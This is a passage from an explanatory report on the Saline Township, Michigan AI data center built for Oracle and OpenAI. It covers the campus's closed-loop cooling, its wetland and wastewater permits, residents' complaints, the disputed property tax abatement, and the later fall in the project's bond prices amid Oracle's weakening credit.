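| Campus only, $16 billion | $36 million | $8 million |
| Campus and equipment, $56 billion | $124 million | $29 million |

These ratios are very high because most of the money buys machinery. They are a poor guide to whether the project is good for the area, which also gets tax revenue and construction work. The companies say more than $5 billion of construction spending, a little under a third of the campus's cost, will go to Michigan contractors and suppliers. But permanent employment is a weak argument for a project of this size, and even the estimate of on-site jobs is a forecast.

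### How closed-loop cooling works

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt of computers gives off about a gigawatt of heat. Many data centers remove it by evaporating water. *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (Grizzel, 2026) cites an Uptime Institute benchmark that such systems use millions of gallons a year for each megawatt of computing. Even at one million gallons per megawatt a year, a 974-megawatt campus cooled this way would use about 2.7 million gallons a day; 974 megawatts is KBRA's figure for the Michigan site.

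The consent judgment rules out that kind of cooling. Grizzel, an Oracle architect, describes the alternative that the company is using in Michigan and at its other new AI campuses:

1. Tankers deliver water for a one-time fill of the pipes.
2. Cool liquid flows to the processors and absorbs heat from them directly.
3. The warm liquid flows to heat exchangers and coils that work like a car's radiator. Fans blow outdoor air across the coils and carry the heat away.
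4. The liquid, now cool again, returns to the processors.

Because the cooling liquid stays in sealed pipes, it needs topping up only if something goes wrong. Oracle (2026) expects the first fill at its New Mexico campus to take about 2.5 million gallons per building. At that rate, the three Michigan data halls would need 7.5 million gallons, or more than a thousand tanker loads. An evaporative system of the same size would use that much water in about three days.

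However, the system needs more electricity. Microsoft used to evaporate water at its data centers to reduce the power needed for cooling, according to GIXtools' *Microsoft to launch zero water consumption cooling for future data centers*. Without evaporation, fans have to move more air, and on hot days the air may be too warm to provide all the cooling. Grizzel's description mentions only fans for cooling the liquid, but the pipefitters' flyer lists chillers and chilled-water pipes, so the Michigan campus will evidently use refrigeration too.

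Oracle has not published how much power the cooling will take. If avoiding evaporation added 10% to the computers' demand, for instance, the campus would need another 97 megawatts. At full power, that would come to about 850,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 7% of the campus's maximum use. Generating that extra power would offset some of the water saved on the site, because many coal and gas plants evaporate water for their own cooling.

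In WDET's *Public meeting to discuss permits for Saline data center, impact on wetlands*, Tim Bruneau, the resident who had criticized the settlement, said that repeated circulation would concentrate antifreeze, rust inhibitors and nitrates in the liquid, which would eventually reach the Saline River. Concentration is mainly a problem in evaporative systems, where evaporating water leaves the chemicals behind. In a sealed loop, the bigger risk is a leak, or careless disposal when workers drain the pipes. Jonathan Furman, a Related Digital vice president, said at a public hearing that tanks would catch any leaks and that the company would take the liquid off the site, Planet Detroit reported.

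### Wetlands and backup generators

EGLE held that hearing online on December 18, 2025, hours after the MPSC approved the electricity contracts. Related Digital wanted to disturb about 10 acres of wetland, put a culvert in a stream and build three outlets for treated stormwater. Planet Detroit reported that one speaker, Dylan Tremba, asked how Michigan could call itself the Great Lakes state if it could not protect its watersheds.

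EGLE issued the permit on January 16. It allows the developer to destroy 9.12 acres of wetland in exchange for acquiring 13.68 acres, or 1.5 acres for each acre lost, elsewhere in the River Raisin watershed, which includes the Saline River. But replacement wetland several miles away does little for residents who value the existing wetland for protecting water quality near their homes. The permit also allows two outlets in the Saline River's 100-year floodplain, the area with a 1% chance of flooding in any year.

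Michigan Enjoyer quotes an internal message in which an EGLE official complained that the agency's recommendations had been "generally overridden or ignored to this point". The complaint suggests that some staff wanted more changes than they got, but one official's message is not enough to show that the permit was improper.

The air permit drew less attention, perhaps because the campus will have so few generators. It covers 14 diesel backup generators and a diesel fire pump. ENR counts 12 emergency generators and says a data center of similar size would normally need almost 600. EGLE expects the equipment to emit about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, below the 250 tons that would make the campus a major source of pollution.

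The generators can supply only about 1% of the campus's load, or roughly 14 megawatts. Ravitz attributed the low number to the on-site substation and the batteries that Oracle is paying for. But those batteries are in other counties and could not help if the lines to the campus failed. Oracle seems prepared to let most of its computers shut down in a long outage, which makes it easier for DTE to disconnect the campus first in an emergency.

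### The Saline River permit

The campus will still produce sewage from its restrooms and kitchens. In November 2025, Related Digital chose to discharge the treated sewage into the Saline River, according to Michigan Enjoyer. The January wetland permit already provided for a wastewater outlet on the river, Planet Detroit reported. The discharge needed a separate state permit, and that request was pending by the end of July 2026 (Braddock, 2026, *Saline River at center of permit request*, WXYZ Detroit).

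The draft permit would allow about 20,000 gallons a day, according to River Raisin Watershed Council's *Public Comment on Draft NPDES Permit No. MI0060445* (2026). That is about 44 gallons for each of the 450 expected workers, which is high for an office but far less than evaporative cooling would use. The limit broadly supports the companies' claim that the campus will use about as much water as an office building.

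EGLE acknowledged that the discharge would also add pollutants and lower the river's quality on some measures, although it would still have to meet state standards, Michigan Enjoyer reports. The city of Saline wanted EGLE to answer its questions before issuing the permit, according to *Saline wants answers from EGLE on proposed data center wastewater permit* (Meerschaert, 2026).

Longoria (2026) reported on December 3, in *EGLE approves wastewater treatment permit for Saline data center*, that EGLE had approved the discharge. The timing suited the developer, which would need somewhere to send sewage once staff moved into the first building. It is unclear whether EGLE changed the draft in response to the comments.

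### Living next to the site

Neighbors first noticed the trucks, and the foundation work brought more of them onto US-12, which is called Michigan Avenue where it passes the site. The Sun Times News (2026) reported that Trustee Tom Hammond later told residents the township had documented four traffic violations connected with the project. Officials expected traffic to ease as crews finished leveling the land.

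Residents at the same meeting complained about round-the-clock construction, lighting and runoff. One said people in the township "deserve to have peace of mind and quiet at some point". The consent judgment limits noise at the property line to 55 decibels, but it is unclear whether that limit applies during construction or whether anyone has measured the noise. It is also unclear whether the work has affected any wells. Filling the cooling system from tankers should reduce the risk to wells, depending on where the water comes from.

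Some residents remained angry with the township and urged the board to replace its attorney, Fred Lucas, and its planning consultant. Michigan townships elect their boards in presidential election years, so the members who settled the lawsuit do not face a regular election until 2028. A recall could remove them sooner. However, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) found that Michigan residents who tried to recall officials over data center votes had struggled to get the recalls onto the ballot.

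The June 1 ceremony, open only to invited guests, was much friendlier. The guests included Whitmer, union leaders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sean McGarvey, the president of North America's Building Trades Unions, praised the project for planning its workforce from the start. The site's landowners had also backed the project by joining the developer's lawsuit. WXYZ described nearby residents as divided.

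At the ceremony the companies promised $10 million to expand the Saline Recreation Center, including a larger pool and a lazy river. OpenAI said the city of Saline had identified the center as a priority. The gift is larger than the settlement's $8 million for fire and emergency services. It should benefit many families in the area, but it offers no specific benefit to the people who live beside the construction site.

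In November, one of Oracle's two chief executives acknowledged that the technology industry had handled community relations badly, according to Blitchok's *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout* (2026). By then the admission could do Oracle little harm in Saline Township, but the company still needed permits and public support at other sites.

### What other townships did

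Saline Township first responded by trying to prevent more data centers. Its board began preparing a moratorium early in 2026. "Related Digital is not the last one that's coming to knock on our door," a resident later warned. It is unclear whether the board adopted the moratorium.

Other Michigan communities have also adopted moratoriums, though nobody knows how well they will work, according to coverage linked in *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026). A moratorium gives a township time to write rules on noise, water and location, but it does not remove the threat of an exclusionary zoning suit, which led Saline Township's board to settle.

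Van Buren Township, near Detroit's main airport, took a different approach with Google's one-gigawatt project. Its planning commission approved the site plan 5–1 on October 14, 2026, and several members praised Google for working with the township to limit noise. Blitchok reports that neighbors were already complaining about construction noise and dust, and that Wayne County had halted work at the site by the end of November.

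It is hard to show that Saline Township's experience caused any of these decisions, because communities across the state were facing their own proposals. Blitchok reports that advocacy groups expect a statewide moratorium under Jocelyn Benson, who was elected governor in November. Benson's husband, Ryan Friedrichs, represented Related Digital before the Saline City Council in November 2025, according to Michigan Enjoyer. A moratorium on new projects would probably not affect The Barn, which already has its main permits and is well into construction.

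## July 2026 onward: the property tax break and the $43 billion valuation

The October 2025 settlement committed Saline Township to a tax break as well as a data center, which then had a stated value of $4.8 billion. By July 2026, Oracle valued the project at $43 billion and wanted a tax break worth a reported $147 million a year. The township board voted on July 14 to limit the break to the original $4.8 billion, but backed down three days later.

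### How the local tax break works

The abatement is based on a law that Michigan passed to attract and keep factories. The Michigan Legislature's *Plant Rehabilitation and Industrial Development Districts* (1974) lets a company in a specially created district pay a lower "specific tax" instead of ordinary property tax. For a new facility, the specific tax is about half the ordinary tax for up to 12 years. The reduction applies to buildings (real property) and to equipment such as servers (personal property), but not to land.

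Michigan taxes property on half of its market value. If a building is worth $100 million and the local rates add up to $40 for every $1,000 of taxable value, the ordinary bill is $2 million a year, and the tax break cuts it to about $1 million. The saving can be slightly less than half because the state education tax normally applies in full.

The township must first hold a public hearing and create an industrial development district. The company then applies for an Industrial Facilities Exemption Certificate, and the township board has 60 days to approve or reject the application. The three-member State Tax Commission makes the final decision.

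The applicant was an Oracle subsidiary, Oracle Cloud Services LLC, according to Michigan Advance. Oracle's leases require it to pay the property taxes on the campus, so the saving goes to Oracle and not to the project company. The bondholders have an indirect interest in the saving because unpaid property tax generally ranks ahead of a mortgage. If Oracle stopped paying, the project company would have to pay the tax or risk losing the campus to the tax authorities, and a smaller bill would be easier to cover.

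### The state exemption

A separate 2025 law exempts large data centers from Michigan's sales and use taxes. The state charges 6% on goods bought in Michigan and on goods that a company buys elsewhere and brings in, which would include most servers. To qualify for the exemption, a company has to invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 well-paid jobs.

The Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Enterprise Data Center Guidelines* set the exemption to run from April 22, 2025 to the end of 2050. It lasts until the end of 2065 on former power plant sites and brownfields (usually contaminated or derelict land), but on farmland in Saline Township it would presumably end in 2050. The state can also end a company's exemption and demand that the company repay everything it has saved.

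On $27 billion of equipment, the exemption would save about $1.6 billion, and more if Oracle replaced the chips before 2050. That is close to what the local break would save over 12 years. The township loses nothing directly from the state exemption, but Michigan spends much of its sales tax on schools. It is unclear whether Oracle has obtained the certificate it needs. Governor Whitmer's October 2025 release, reprinted by The Saline Post, called legislation to lower the cost of AI infrastructure a "key factor" in winning the project.

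### What the campus costs

Four figures for the cost of the campus have circulated, and they measure different things.

| Figure | When people used it | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion | October 2025 settlement | The project described in the original abatement request |
| $7 billion | October 2025 to January 2026 | The announced investment, with no public breakdown |
| $16 billion | From April 2026 | Developing and financing the campus, without Oracle's computers |
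| $43 billion | From July 2026 | Buildings and equipment, as valued by Oracle for its tax application |

The $43 billion valuation must include servers and chips. Oracle asked for a reduction on both real and personal property, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026), and the whole campus without computers costs $16 billion. At least $27 billion of the valuation is therefore equipment that the bonds do not pay for. The amount is probably higher, because the $16 billion also covers costs that aren't taxable property, such as interest during construction.

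Oracle equips the halls, though OpenAI may prepay for some of the chips or supply its own. Prepayment shouldn't change the valuation, since Oracle would still own the chips, but chips that OpenAI supplied might not appear in Oracle's application. That could help explain why the $43 billion valuation is $13 billion less than the $56 billion total that Bridge Michigan has reported for the campus and its equipment. Oracle may also have left out equipment it plans to install later.

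The two oldest figures are harder to explain. ClickOnDetroit was still using the $7 billion figure in late January 2026, less than three months before the developer announced $16 billion of financing. Building costs do not normally double that quickly, so the earlier totals probably left out some of the power equipment, cooling and financing costs. The $4.8 billion may have covered little more than the buildings.

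The size of the tax break the township originally promised depends on what the first application covered. If it covered only buildings, Oracle would have paid full tax on its computers, and the new request extended the break to tens of billions of dollars of property that the township had never agreed to include. If it covered computers too, the original estimate was far too low, and Oracle could argue that the township had always agreed to halve the tax on everything.

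### Three meetings in July

On July 8, residents packed a township meeting, and the board put off its decision. Lee (2026) reported in *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement* that the board had until July 18 to act.

The board met again on July 14 and listened to nearly two hours of objections. Tom Hammond, by then the township supervisor, had told the audience beforehand that the board could not refuse the tax break. "To deny this and stop the development would be a violation," he said, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). The board unanimously approved a 12-year, 50% reduction on the first $4.8 billion of value. The remaining $38.2 billion will be taxed in full.

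The township argued that the parties had settled on the basis of a $4.8 billion project, so it owed a tax break for a project of that size. Brenda Stumbo, the supervisor of nearby Ypsilanti Township, similarly said that the application attached to the settlement gave a cost of $4 billion, not $43 billion (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*).

The public response came from Related Digital rather than Oracle. Kathleen Corless, a spokesperson for Related, said the company was "evaluating the validity of the Board's actions" and considered the vote inconsistent with the consent judgment.

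On Friday, July 17, one day before the deadline, the board voted 5–0 to remove the cap. *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (Meerschaert, 2026) reports that David Landry, the lawyer who had represented the township in the developer's suit, advised it to approve the full break. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the cap would have violated the consent judgment and exposed the township to damages and legal costs. Some residents felt betrayed, while others thought the board was right to put legal compliance first.

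No court ruled on the cap, so it is unclear whether the township would have lost. The outcome would have depended on whether the judgment required the board to approve only the application it had seen in October 2025 or any later application for the same campus. The narrower reading is at least plausible if the original application was attached to the judgment. But the township had little reason to test it in court, because most of the extra tax would have gone to schools and the county, while the township alone would have faced the claim for damages.

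The board kept a second condition it had added on July 14, a "clawback" that lets the township collect the taxes Oracle avoided if the project is not completed or does not operate for the full 12 years. OpenAI's computing contract reportedly ends in 2032, well within that period. If Oracle closed the campus after six years of the break, it would owe the township about $880 million at the average rate of saving, on top of its rent and its payments to DTE. This gives Oracle another reason to keep the campus running. It is unclear whether any collateral backs the clawback, so the township might have to compete with Oracle's other creditors.

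### What the cap would have been worth

At the full valuation, the campus would owe an average of about $294 million a year in property tax over 12 years without a break, and $147 million with one. Of the $147 million, $105 million would go to state and local education and $27 million to Washtenaw County, according to township documents obtained by Bridge Michigan. That leaves $15 million for all other recipients, including the township.

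The township published no estimate for the cap, so the figures here are rough. The original $4.8 billion is 11.2% of the $43 billion valuation. If the tax saving shrinks in the same proportion, a capped break would save Oracle about $16 million a year, consistent with Bridge Michigan's "less than $20 million". Oracle would then have paid $278 million a year instead of $147 million. The table divides that extra money in the proportions used in the township documents.

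| Recipient | Annual tax with the full break | With the cap (estimated) | Lost when the board removed the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local education | $105 million | $198 million | $93 million |
| Washtenaw County | $27 million | $51 million | $24 million |
| Township and others | $15 million | $28 million | $13 million |
| Total | $147 million | $278 million | $131 million |

The cap would have been worth nearly $1.6 billion over 12 years, though that estimate is probably a little high. Computers lose value much faster than buildings, so a cap based on a project made up mostly of buildings would have protected more of Oracle's saving than simple proportions suggest.

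The same depreciation makes the annual averages misleading. The average tax bill of $294 million is about $14 for every $1,000 of the initial taxable value, roughly a third of the common rate for business property in Michigan. The forecast must therefore include a steep drop in taxable value as the equipment ages. Revenue would be much higher than average in the early years and lower in the later ones, unless Oracle installed new chips. A school district or county that budgeted for the average every year could run short of money by the mid-2030s.

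Even with the full break, the forecast is far larger than the $8 million a year for schools and at least $1.6 million for the township that Pitcock promised in 2025. If the $1.6 million rose in proportion to the valuation, it would be about $14 million, close to the $15 million in the township documents that does not go to education or the county. Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed* puts the township's present property tax revenue at about $754,000 a year, so the township could collect nearly 20 times that amount from the campus alone.

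Much of the schools' share goes through the state. Michigan guarantees districts a set amount per pupil for most of their operating costs, so additional local tax largely replaces state money. Ann Arbor SPARK (2025), the region's economic development organization, acknowledged this but said the Saline district benefits directly from several local school taxes, including one that pays off school debt. The $105 million should help schools across Michigan, but only part of it would reach classrooms in Saline.

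### The arguments over the break

Oracle said the project would bring in an average of more than $150 million a year, 2,000 times what the farmland it replaces had brought in, according to Lee. That implies the farmland brought in about $75,000 a year. SPARK had argued for the campus on the grounds that other regions already host such projects and that Ann Arbor should not be "the only region without this type of investment".

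The comparison with farmland supports the data center better than it supports the tax break, because it assumes that there would be no campus without the break. By July 2026, the financing had closed and hundreds of people were working on the site, so the choice was between collecting half of the campus's tax and collecting all of it. Oracle's better argument is that the township promised the break before construction began. A company that invests because of a promise can reasonably expect the other side to keep it, even if the promise turns out to be expensive.

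Tim Bruneau, the Saline resident who had criticized the 2025 settlement, also criticized the larger request. "Billionaires and greedy politicians are never going to be satisfied," he told the board, according to Michigan Public. He said they sue when they do not get what they want. Kurt Smith, an activist from Berlin Township, asked where the local wildlife's tax abatement was.

Some policymakers objected to the kind of business that was benefiting. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, writes that local abatements were created for manufacturers with large workforces, and that this one appears to be the largest in the state's history. The average saving of $147 million a year is about $327,000 for each of the 450 expected on-site jobs, probably several times what most of those workers will earn. The capped break would have cost about $36,000 per job.

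Gardner also notes that the local break is in addition to the state exemption, and that other Michigan communities face requests for property tax cuts worth billions of dollars. In neighboring Wayne County, commissioners overrode the county executive's veto in a dispute over tax incentives for Google's campus, according to CBS News' *Wayne County commissioners override Warren Evans' veto* (2026).

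The case for honoring a promise of some tax break is strong, but it is much weaker if the break covers nine times the original value, unless Oracle can show that the first application already included the computers.

### The challenge at the State Tax Commission

The township's approval was not final. On August 12, Kathryn Haushalter, the neighbor who had tried to reopen the settlement, and Ellis Boal, an attorney from Charlevoix, wrote to the State Tax Commission asking it to deny the certificate.

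Boal said the township never held the public hearing that the law requires before it creates an industrial development district. It had announced one for September 10, 2025, the night the board refused the rezoning. After that vote, the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told members that they no longer needed a hearing on the abatement, according to the letter, which cites a video of the meeting. The board created the district by resolution on October 15, the day the parties filed the consent judgment. Boal argues that the lack of a hearing made the district invalid, so Oracle could not apply for a certificate.

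A township could normally correct such a mistake by holding the hearing and starting again. Boal said it was too late, because a company must apply no later than six months after construction begins. Oracle's application gives February 6, 2026 as the start date, so the last day for a new application was about August 6, six days before the letter. Oracle's existing application seems to have been on time. If the July 18 deadline reflects the 60 days the law gives a township, Oracle applied around May 19, less than four months after it says work began.

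The objection is stronger than the earlier claim that the board had settled the lawsuit in secret. A video contradicted that claim, but here the video appears to support Haushalter's side. The township has not given its own account. Michael Homier, a lawyer assisting it, said he could not comment because he had not received the letter, and neither Hammond nor Oracle responded to Michigan Advance. The township might argue that residents had a chance to speak at the September meeting, or that the court's judgment cured any defect. The second argument would be difficult because, as Boal notes in the letter, the judgment required the township to hold a hearing.

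A denial could also hurt the township. Related Digital and Oracle could say they lost the tax break because the township broke its promises in the settlement, and ask it to pay. Schools and the county would collect the full tax, while the township could again be the only public body facing a lawsuit.

The commission sometimes refuses these certificates. In *Delta Business Center LLC v. Delta Charter Township* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2019), a company appealed after the commission denied it an exemption under the same law and a trial court upheld the denial. Oracle would presumably also appeal if it were refused a certificate.

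Boal told the commission at its August 18 meeting that he would speak about an abatement at a later one. The Michigan State Tax Commission's *DRAFT Meeting Minutes August 18 2026* (2026) record no discussion of Oracle's certificate. The commission was due to meet again on October 20 but does not appear to have ruled on the application by early December, so the township's July 17 approval of the full break is the latest known decision. The commission's next regular meeting is scheduled for December 15, 2026, according to its *State Tax Commission Meeting Notice*. Certificates normally take effect on the last day of the year in which the commission issues them, so if it decides after December, Oracle could have to pay a year of full tax on whatever it has built and installed by then.

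## May to December 2026: the bonds fall and PIMCO sells

For a few weeks after the April sale, the Michigan notes traded around par, slightly above their official issue price. By late July they had fallen to about 95 cents on the dollar, according to the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished. By late October they were at about 88 cents, which appears to be the most recent published price. That figure comes from 杨, who summarized a later Bloomberg report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn and cited Trace, the system through which US dealers report bond trades.

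| Date in 2026 | Price, in cents on the dollar | Yield to maturity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, at issue | 98.75 | 7.65% |
| Soon after the sale | About 100 | 7.5% |
| Late July | About 95 | 8.1% |
| Late October | About 88 | 9.1% |

The yields assume that the project company pays only interest until October 2032 and then repays the notes in 13 level annual payments.

### What a price of 88 means

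At a price of 88, the 7.5% coupon gives a buyer 8.5% a year on the purchase price. This figure, the current yield, leaves out the buyer's gain when the bonds are repaid at face value.

Investors who paid the issue price have lost 10.75 cents on each dollar of notes, or about $1.5 billion across the $14 billion issue. An investor who keeps the notes will still receive every payment if Oracle pays its rent. But mutual funds value their holdings every day, so savers in a fund that owns the notes have already taken their share of the loss.

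The fall in the notes' price doesn't change what the project company owes, which is still $1.05 billion of interest a year and $14 billion of principal, because investors trade the notes among themselves. Its owners borrowed at 7.65%, and the same loan would now cost them around 9.1%. Their right to repay early has lost most of its value because they would have to refinance at the higher rate.

The next developer with an Oracle lease would have to match the 9.1% that investors can now earn on the Michigan notes. On another $14 billion of debt, the increase in yield since April would add about $200 million a year in interest. The developer would have to recover that through the rent, accept a smaller profit or drop the project, so the fall in the notes' price matters to Oracle even though Oracle did not issue them.

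### PIMCO sells half

By late October PIMCO had sold about half of its $10 billion of Michigan notes, according to 杨, who cites regulatory filings but doesn't name the funds or give dates. 杨 also says that PIMCO sold when prices were relatively high. PIMCO still holds about $5 billion, or about 36% of the issue, and is one of the largest holders.

It is hard to tell whether PIMCO made money on those sales. In July, with the notes at 95, Bloomberg reported that PIMCO held about $10 billion of them. If that figure was current, PIMCO sold its $5 billion between late July and late October, while the price fell from 95 to 88. PIMCO had reportedly bought below the issue price. If it paid 97, selling all $5 billion at 95 would have lost it $100 million, about as much as it had earned in interest on those notes by the end of July, so it would have roughly broken even. It would have done worse on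 anything it sold later.

The July figure may instead have described PIMCO's original purchase. If PIMCO sold near par in May or June, it made about $150 million on the same assumption. The filings make an early sale more likely, because US mutual funds generally publish their holdings about two months after a quarter ends, so those available in October would mostly show summer holdings. But the filings cover only some of PIMCO's clients. The claim that PIMCO locked in a profit is therefore plausible for the Michigan bonds but not established.

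PIMCO's profit on the bonds for Meta's Louisiana data center is much clearer. They rose from par to more than 110 cents on the dollar within about a week in October 2025 (The Real Deal, *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt*, 2025), and PIMCO soon sold more than $1 billion of them.

PIMCO may have sold the Michigan bonds without changing its mind about the campus. In early April, before the deal existed, Bloomberg reported that PIMCO might pass some of the debt on to other investors. A large investor can get a discount by committing early, then sell part of its holding once the deal is done. Ivascyn, PIMCO's investment chief, had also said that AI infrastructure was "not a sector where we want to be overweight".

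PIMCO has nevertheless been cautious about newer deals. It declined to lend to Oracle's New Mexico project, and it stayed out of both a large debt sale by Broadcom and Anthropic and about $11 billion of junk bonds from SoftBank. But it did take $4 billion of a SpaceX financing.

The buyers of PIMCO's notes probably have paper losses. An institution that paid 97 cents on the dollar is down 9 cents, and the losses would total $450 million if all $5 billion of the notes sold at that price.

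### Oracle's credit gets weaker

On July 9, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. PPC Land reported that S&P expected cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue to almost 60% by fiscal 2028, which would make the company less like a software business with steady, recurring income.

S&P could cut the rating again if Oracle's debt stays above 4.5 times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. S&P analyst Andrew Chang expected the ratio to peak at 4.4, according to Ranganathan's *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. At Oracle's earnings in the year to May 2026, the gap between 4.4 and 4.5 is only about $3 billion of debt, though it would grow with earnings. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have ratios below 1.

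The other large agencies have kept their ratings unchanged. Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating on November 2 but kept the negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's estimated that Oracle's AI program could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased buildings. It also cited Oracle's dependence on OpenAI and noted that the company had spent $35 billion more than its cash income in the year to August. Fitch still rated Oracle BBB, which is equivalent to Baa2.

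Oracle sold another $10 billion of bonds on the day of the Moody's decision, along with $10 billion of stock. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) reports that the longest bonds, due in 2046, pay 8.65%. The bonds due in February 2046 that Oracle sold nine months earlier pay 6.55%. Oracle sold the stock 11% below the previous closing price. The stock sale hurt shareholders but helped lenders, including the Michigan noteholders, because Oracle never has to repay the money.

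The price of default swaps on Oracle's debt rose even more sharply than the company's borrowing costs. In late April, insuring $100 of the debt cost about $1.77 a year. By early August it cost $2.15, an 18-year high, while swaps on Oracle's main rivals cost about 80 cents. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts the price at around $3.00 on November 12. Under the assumptions used for the April price, that would imply a default risk of about 5% a year, or a little over one in five across five years, though swap prices probably still overstate the real risk.

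Dubitsky, a persistent critic of Oracle's ratings, thinks they are six steps too high. He puts the company's debt at 9.3 times its earnings, apparently by counting lease and equipment commitments. That method compares future payments with current earnings, so it overstates the burden if the new data centers earn what Oracle expects. The figure would be more accurate if OpenAI could not pay.

A downgrade of Oracle can hurt the Michigan noteholders without reducing the rent. Ranganathan describes their debt as "explicitly linked to Oracle's rating" but doesn't explain the link. The notes have a fixed coupon, and nothing published suggests that it rises when Oracle's rating falls. It is more likely that the notes' own rating depends on Oracle's credit, since KBRA had warned that weaker tenant credit could lead it to downgrade the notes. If KBRA has kept its BBB rating since April, it now rates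 the notes one notch higher than S&P rates Oracle.

If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, Oracle would still owe the same rent, but the notes would probably be cut to junk too. Investors whose rules require investment-grade debt might then have to sell them.

### The notice to Project Jupiter

On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, a large data center campus in New Mexico that Oracle is due to lease. Oracle sent the notice over delays in securing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). The developer is a unit of Blue Owl, and banks lent $18 billion for the project. The notice gave Oracle's landlords a new reason to worry, because force majeure can excuse a party to a contract from meeting an obligation on time when the cause is beyond its control,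 such as a flood or a government order.

New Mexico's land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans that summer, causing delays. Residents had been fighting the project since at least 2025 (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*).

Oracle's notice reserved a right to delay its payments but did not cancel the lease, and a landlord can dispute whether a delay qualifies. Oracle said it was not leaving and both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle wanted protection from paying rent if construction delays pushed back the planned 2028 opening.

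Oracle also said the project was on schedule. That can be true even though power is late, if the developer still has time to catch up before 2028. But a tenant confident of the date would have less need to protect itself. Peck reported that analysts at RBC Capital Markets thought Oracle's view of the risk had changed enough to justify "legal cover".

Peck suggests that bond investors should take some comfort from a tenant's ability to back away from data center commitments. This is reasonable for holders of Oracle's own bonds, because Oracle keeps more cash if it doesn't pay for an unfinished building. A project's lenders have the opposite interest, because the tenant's rent repays them.

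The New Mexico loans later traded at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky. Ehsan (2026) reported in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that in early November an unnamed seller offered about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million, including part of the debt on the site. It is unclear what bids the seller received.

A price of 90 for the New Mexico construction loans is a worse sign than a price of 88 for the Michigan notes. Interest on construction loans normally moves with market rates, so a general rise in rates has little effect on their price. They also last only a few years, so a discount adds more to a buyer's annual return. If the New Mexico loans have about four years left, a buyer at 90 earns around 3 percentage points a year more than the original lenders agreed to, while the yield on the Michigan notes has risen by less than half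 as much.

### Could Oracle do the same in Michigan?

KBRA found that Oracle's rent in Michigan starts on fixed dates and that Oracle cannot cancel a lease because a building is late. But a lease with a fixed start date can still let the tenant postpone that date after a force majeure event. The Michigan leases are not public, so nobody outside the deal can rule that out. The lenders who insisted that Oracle pay for unused capacity had an obvious reason to ask for strict terms on postponement too, but it is unclear whether they did.

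Oracle would have fewer grounds for complaint in Michigan. The campus has its main permits, a full set of transmission towers and an electricity contract that state regulators have approved, while Project Jupiter was short of power and had lost an important land decision. A similar dispute would probably be about the electricity supply. DTE could finish its substation late, or the Court of Appeals could cancel the approval of the contracts. If the court did so, Oracle might struggle to show that the ruling had left it without power, because DTE says it must serve any customer in its territory.

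A successful claim would probably delay some of the rent rather than cancel it, so the main danger to the notes would be a long delay.

### Why the notes fell

Oracle's own bonds are the best comparison, because their yields depend on interest rates and Oracle's credit but not on events in Saline Township. For April, the table uses the yield BondbloX reported on Oracle's 2045 bonds. The nearest equivalent in the autumn is the 2046 bond that Oracle sold on November 2.

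| Measure | April 2026 | October–November 2026 | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on the Michigan notes (calculated) | 7.65% | 9.1% | +1.45 |
| Yield on Oracle's bonds due 2045–46 | 6.98% | 8.65% | +1.67 |
| Extra yield on the Michigan notes | 0.67 | 0.45 | -0.22 |
| Yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt | 1.77% | 3.00% | +1.23 |

The yield on the Michigan notes rose slightly less than the yield on Oracle's own bonds, so the extra yield on the notes over Oracle's bonds seems to have shrunk. It should have grown if investors had become worried about the site, the builder or the appeals over the electricity contracts.

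The comparison is inexact, partly because buyers of the 2045 bonds may have accepted a lower yield. Those bonds have a low coupon and cost only 70 cents on the dollar in April, so a buyer had less to lose in a default. New bonds also tend to pay a little more than old ones. If those differences account for 0.3 points of the increase in Oracle's yield, the extra yield on the Michigan notes has barely changed. Either way, there is little sign that problems in Michigan caused the fall.

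General interest rates explain some of the fall. A rise of half a percentage point in the yields of Treasuries, the US government's bonds, would lower the notes' price by nearly 4 cents on the dollar. But banks first marketed Oracle's 20-year bonds in November at about 3.6 percentage points above Treasuries, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). The final coupon was 8.65%, which implies a 20-year Treasury yield of about 5%, or slightly more if the banks reduced the spread before the sale.

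The jump in swap prices makes it very unlikely that Treasuries alone raised Oracle's yield by 1.67 points. For that to have happened, Treasuries would have had to yield about 3.4% in April. Oracle's spread over them would then have been 3.6 points in April, the same as in November, which would mean investors saw no more risk in the company in November than in April.

The large supply of AI-related debt is harder to separate from the other causes. Investors can hold only so much debt from one industry, and they ask for higher yields as the supply grows. Bonds with no connection to Oracle have also fallen, which is one sign of this. Bonds linked to Broadcom were trading at about 96 in late October, 杨 reported, and Meta's Louisiana bonds had dropped too. The cost of insuring Meta's debt reached a record after Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company would spend even more on AI.

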